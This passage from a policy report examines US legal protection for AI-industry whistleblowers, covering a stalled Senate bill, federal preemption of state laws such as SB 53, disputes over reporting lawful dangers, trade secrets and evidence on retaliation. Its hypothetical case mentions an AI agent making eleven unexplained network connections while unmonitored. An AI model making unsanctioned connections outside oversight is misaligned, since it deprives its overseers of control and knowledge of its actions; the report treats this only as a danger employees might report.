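A single senator can stop that procedure by objecting. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes senators from both parties blocking a string of unrelated bills this way in the same period. The attempt to use the procedure for this bill failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November. It isn't publicly clear who objected or why, so the failure doesn't show that many senators oppose the bill.

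*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections. If this bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Three of its six original Senate sponsors are Democrats, so the change of majority won't necessarily hurt it.

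### What would happen to state protections

State laws may not last in their present form. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 intended to block states from regulating AI, and some members of Congress want one set of federal rules instead. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most capable models to publish safety plans, report incidents and accept outside audits. Trahan's office says the act would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

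It is unclear from the office's description what would happen to SB 53's whistleblower section, which is in California's Labor Code, separate from the rules on safety frameworks. If a federal law displaced all of SB 53 and had no whistleblower section of its own, covered employees would lose their right to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Section 1102.5 would probably survive because it is a general employment law, and it already covers violations of federal statutes. Staff in California could then report a company that broke the new federal rules, but staff in a state without a similar law might have no protection.

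Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was now reworking the bill so that it would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. That would probably preserve more of the state protections. The new version might also go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes.

### The argument over lawful dangers

The main argument for protecting reports of lawful dangers is that new technology develops faster than the law. A law that protects only reports of violations leaves employees unprotected when they warn of hazards that legislators have not yet thought of. There is precedent for broader protection, which already covers railway workers who report hazardous conditions and employees of the federal government.

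Critics object that nobody can know in advance what such a law requires. An executive can look up whether a rule forbids something, but reasonable engineers disagree about which dangers are "substantial" and which responses are "appropriate". If every disagreement about a release could become a lawsuit, managers might hesitate to overrule anyone, or to give a deserved poor rating to someone who often warns of serious harm. They might also share test results with fewer people, so fewer people could notice a problem.

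This worry is reasonable, but courts have interpreted the phrase before. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a case about a police chief who had warned of thin staffing, a federal appeals court considered how likely, how soon and how serious the harm might be. "This model frightens me" would do badly on all three. Ruth can say that the agent made eleven unexplained connections in six weeks, that nobody was watching, and that the release is nine days away. She can't say how likely harm is, so she might still lose, but a court could assess her claim. These laws also let the company reject her warning, as long as it doesn't punish her for giving it.

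Legislators can avoid some of the vagueness by requiring companies to write down specific commitments and then enforcing them, as SB 53 does with safety frameworks. Executives then know what they have to do, and employees know what counts as a breach. But a commitment can cover only a danger that someone foresaw, so this approach works best alongside a general protection for reports of serious danger.

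The other objection is that protecting disclosures could expose secrets. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let a company obtain a rival's methods by hiring one of its engineers. A public warning about a dangerous ability could also show criminals how to use it. The usual solution is to protect only confidential reports to people who can act on them, as all the American AI laws and bills described here do. Ganz and Koch, who campaign for stronger protection, also advise American legislators against covering public disclosure, because doing so would be unprecedented in the United States.

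An engineer who reveals a trade secret while reporting a lawful danger may not be protected, even if she reports it confidentially. Since 2016, federal law has given people immunity for revealing a trade secret to a government official in confidence, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect only "lawful" acts and doesn't mention trade secrets, so a company could argue that her report was unlawful. She could reply that the bill treats an inadequate response to danger as a "violation", but Congress could make that argument unnecessary by adding a sentence about trade secrets.

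The official who receives the report also has to keep it safe and understand it. Ganz and Koch want agencies that take such reports to have technical experts available. Without them, an agency might file Ruth's eleven log lines and do nothing, and she would have taken a risk for no benefit.

### Evidence on what legal protection achieves

The best-known study of what happens to people who expose fraud, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that employees had exposed about 17 percent of them. In 82 percent of the cases where the employee was named, the employee reported being fired, quitting under pressure, or having their duties significantly changed as a result.

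That figure shows how dangerous it was to expose a fraud, but it may overstate the danger of ordinary warnings. The study covers only scandals that became public, so it leaves out every employee whose manager listened and fixed the problem. The figure also relies on employees' own accounts of how they were treated. Most of the cases began before Sarbanes-Oxley, so they provide little evidence about whether its protections work.

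The study offers more support for awards. In healthcare, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The government is a large customer in healthcare, and whistleblowers can often claim a share of what it recovers. Healthcare also differs in many other ways, so awards may not explain the whole gap, but they plausibly explain some of it.

Awards would do less for emerging risks, because they come out of penalties and a danger that breaks no law brings no penalty. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers no awards, though AI staff can already earn one from the SEC if their tip exposes a large enough fraud on investors. The SEC's awards may encourage staff to report exaggerated claims about a product while doing nothing for someone who knows that its tests are unsafe.

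A right to sue may not change much by itself, as the decision rule from earlier in the report shows. After a colleague's dismissal, the engineer in that example expected a benefit of 10 from speaking up and a loss of 15, from a 15 percent chance of a punishment that would leave her 100 worse off. Suppose a new law gives her a 30 percent chance of winning a lawsuit that would make up 80 of the 100. Punishment would then leave her 76 worse off on average, and her expected loss would fall to 11.4, which is still more than the benefit, so she would keep quiet. If her chance of winning were 50 percent, the expected loss would fall to 9 and she would speak up. The law might also make managers less likely to punish her, but that would affect her decision only if she believed it.

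Much of an AI engineer's pay is in shares, which makes full compensation harder. Suppose she earns $560,000 a year, half of it in shares, and is out of work for two years. She loses $1.12 million. If the court counts only her salary, her back pay is $560,000, and doubling it gives her the $1.12 million she would have earned, with nothing for the delay or for any rise in the share price. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably count lost shares already, but they want this written into the law, because people decide whether to speak up long before a court rules.

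Ganz and Koch also point out that many of these engineers aren't American citizens and depend on their employer for a visa. An engineer who loses her job may have to leave the country and take her children out of school before her case is heard, and double back pay several years later can't undo that. They propose temporary permission to stay while a plausible claim is pending.

Quick support probably matters too, since Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that workers filed more safety complaints when unemployment benefits rose. These benefits arrive within weeks and don't require a lawsuit over the employer's motives. However, American states generally deny them to people fired for misconduct. An engineer fired for allegedly breaking confidentiality rules could therefore lose this income too, at least until she persuades an official that the allegation was a pretext.
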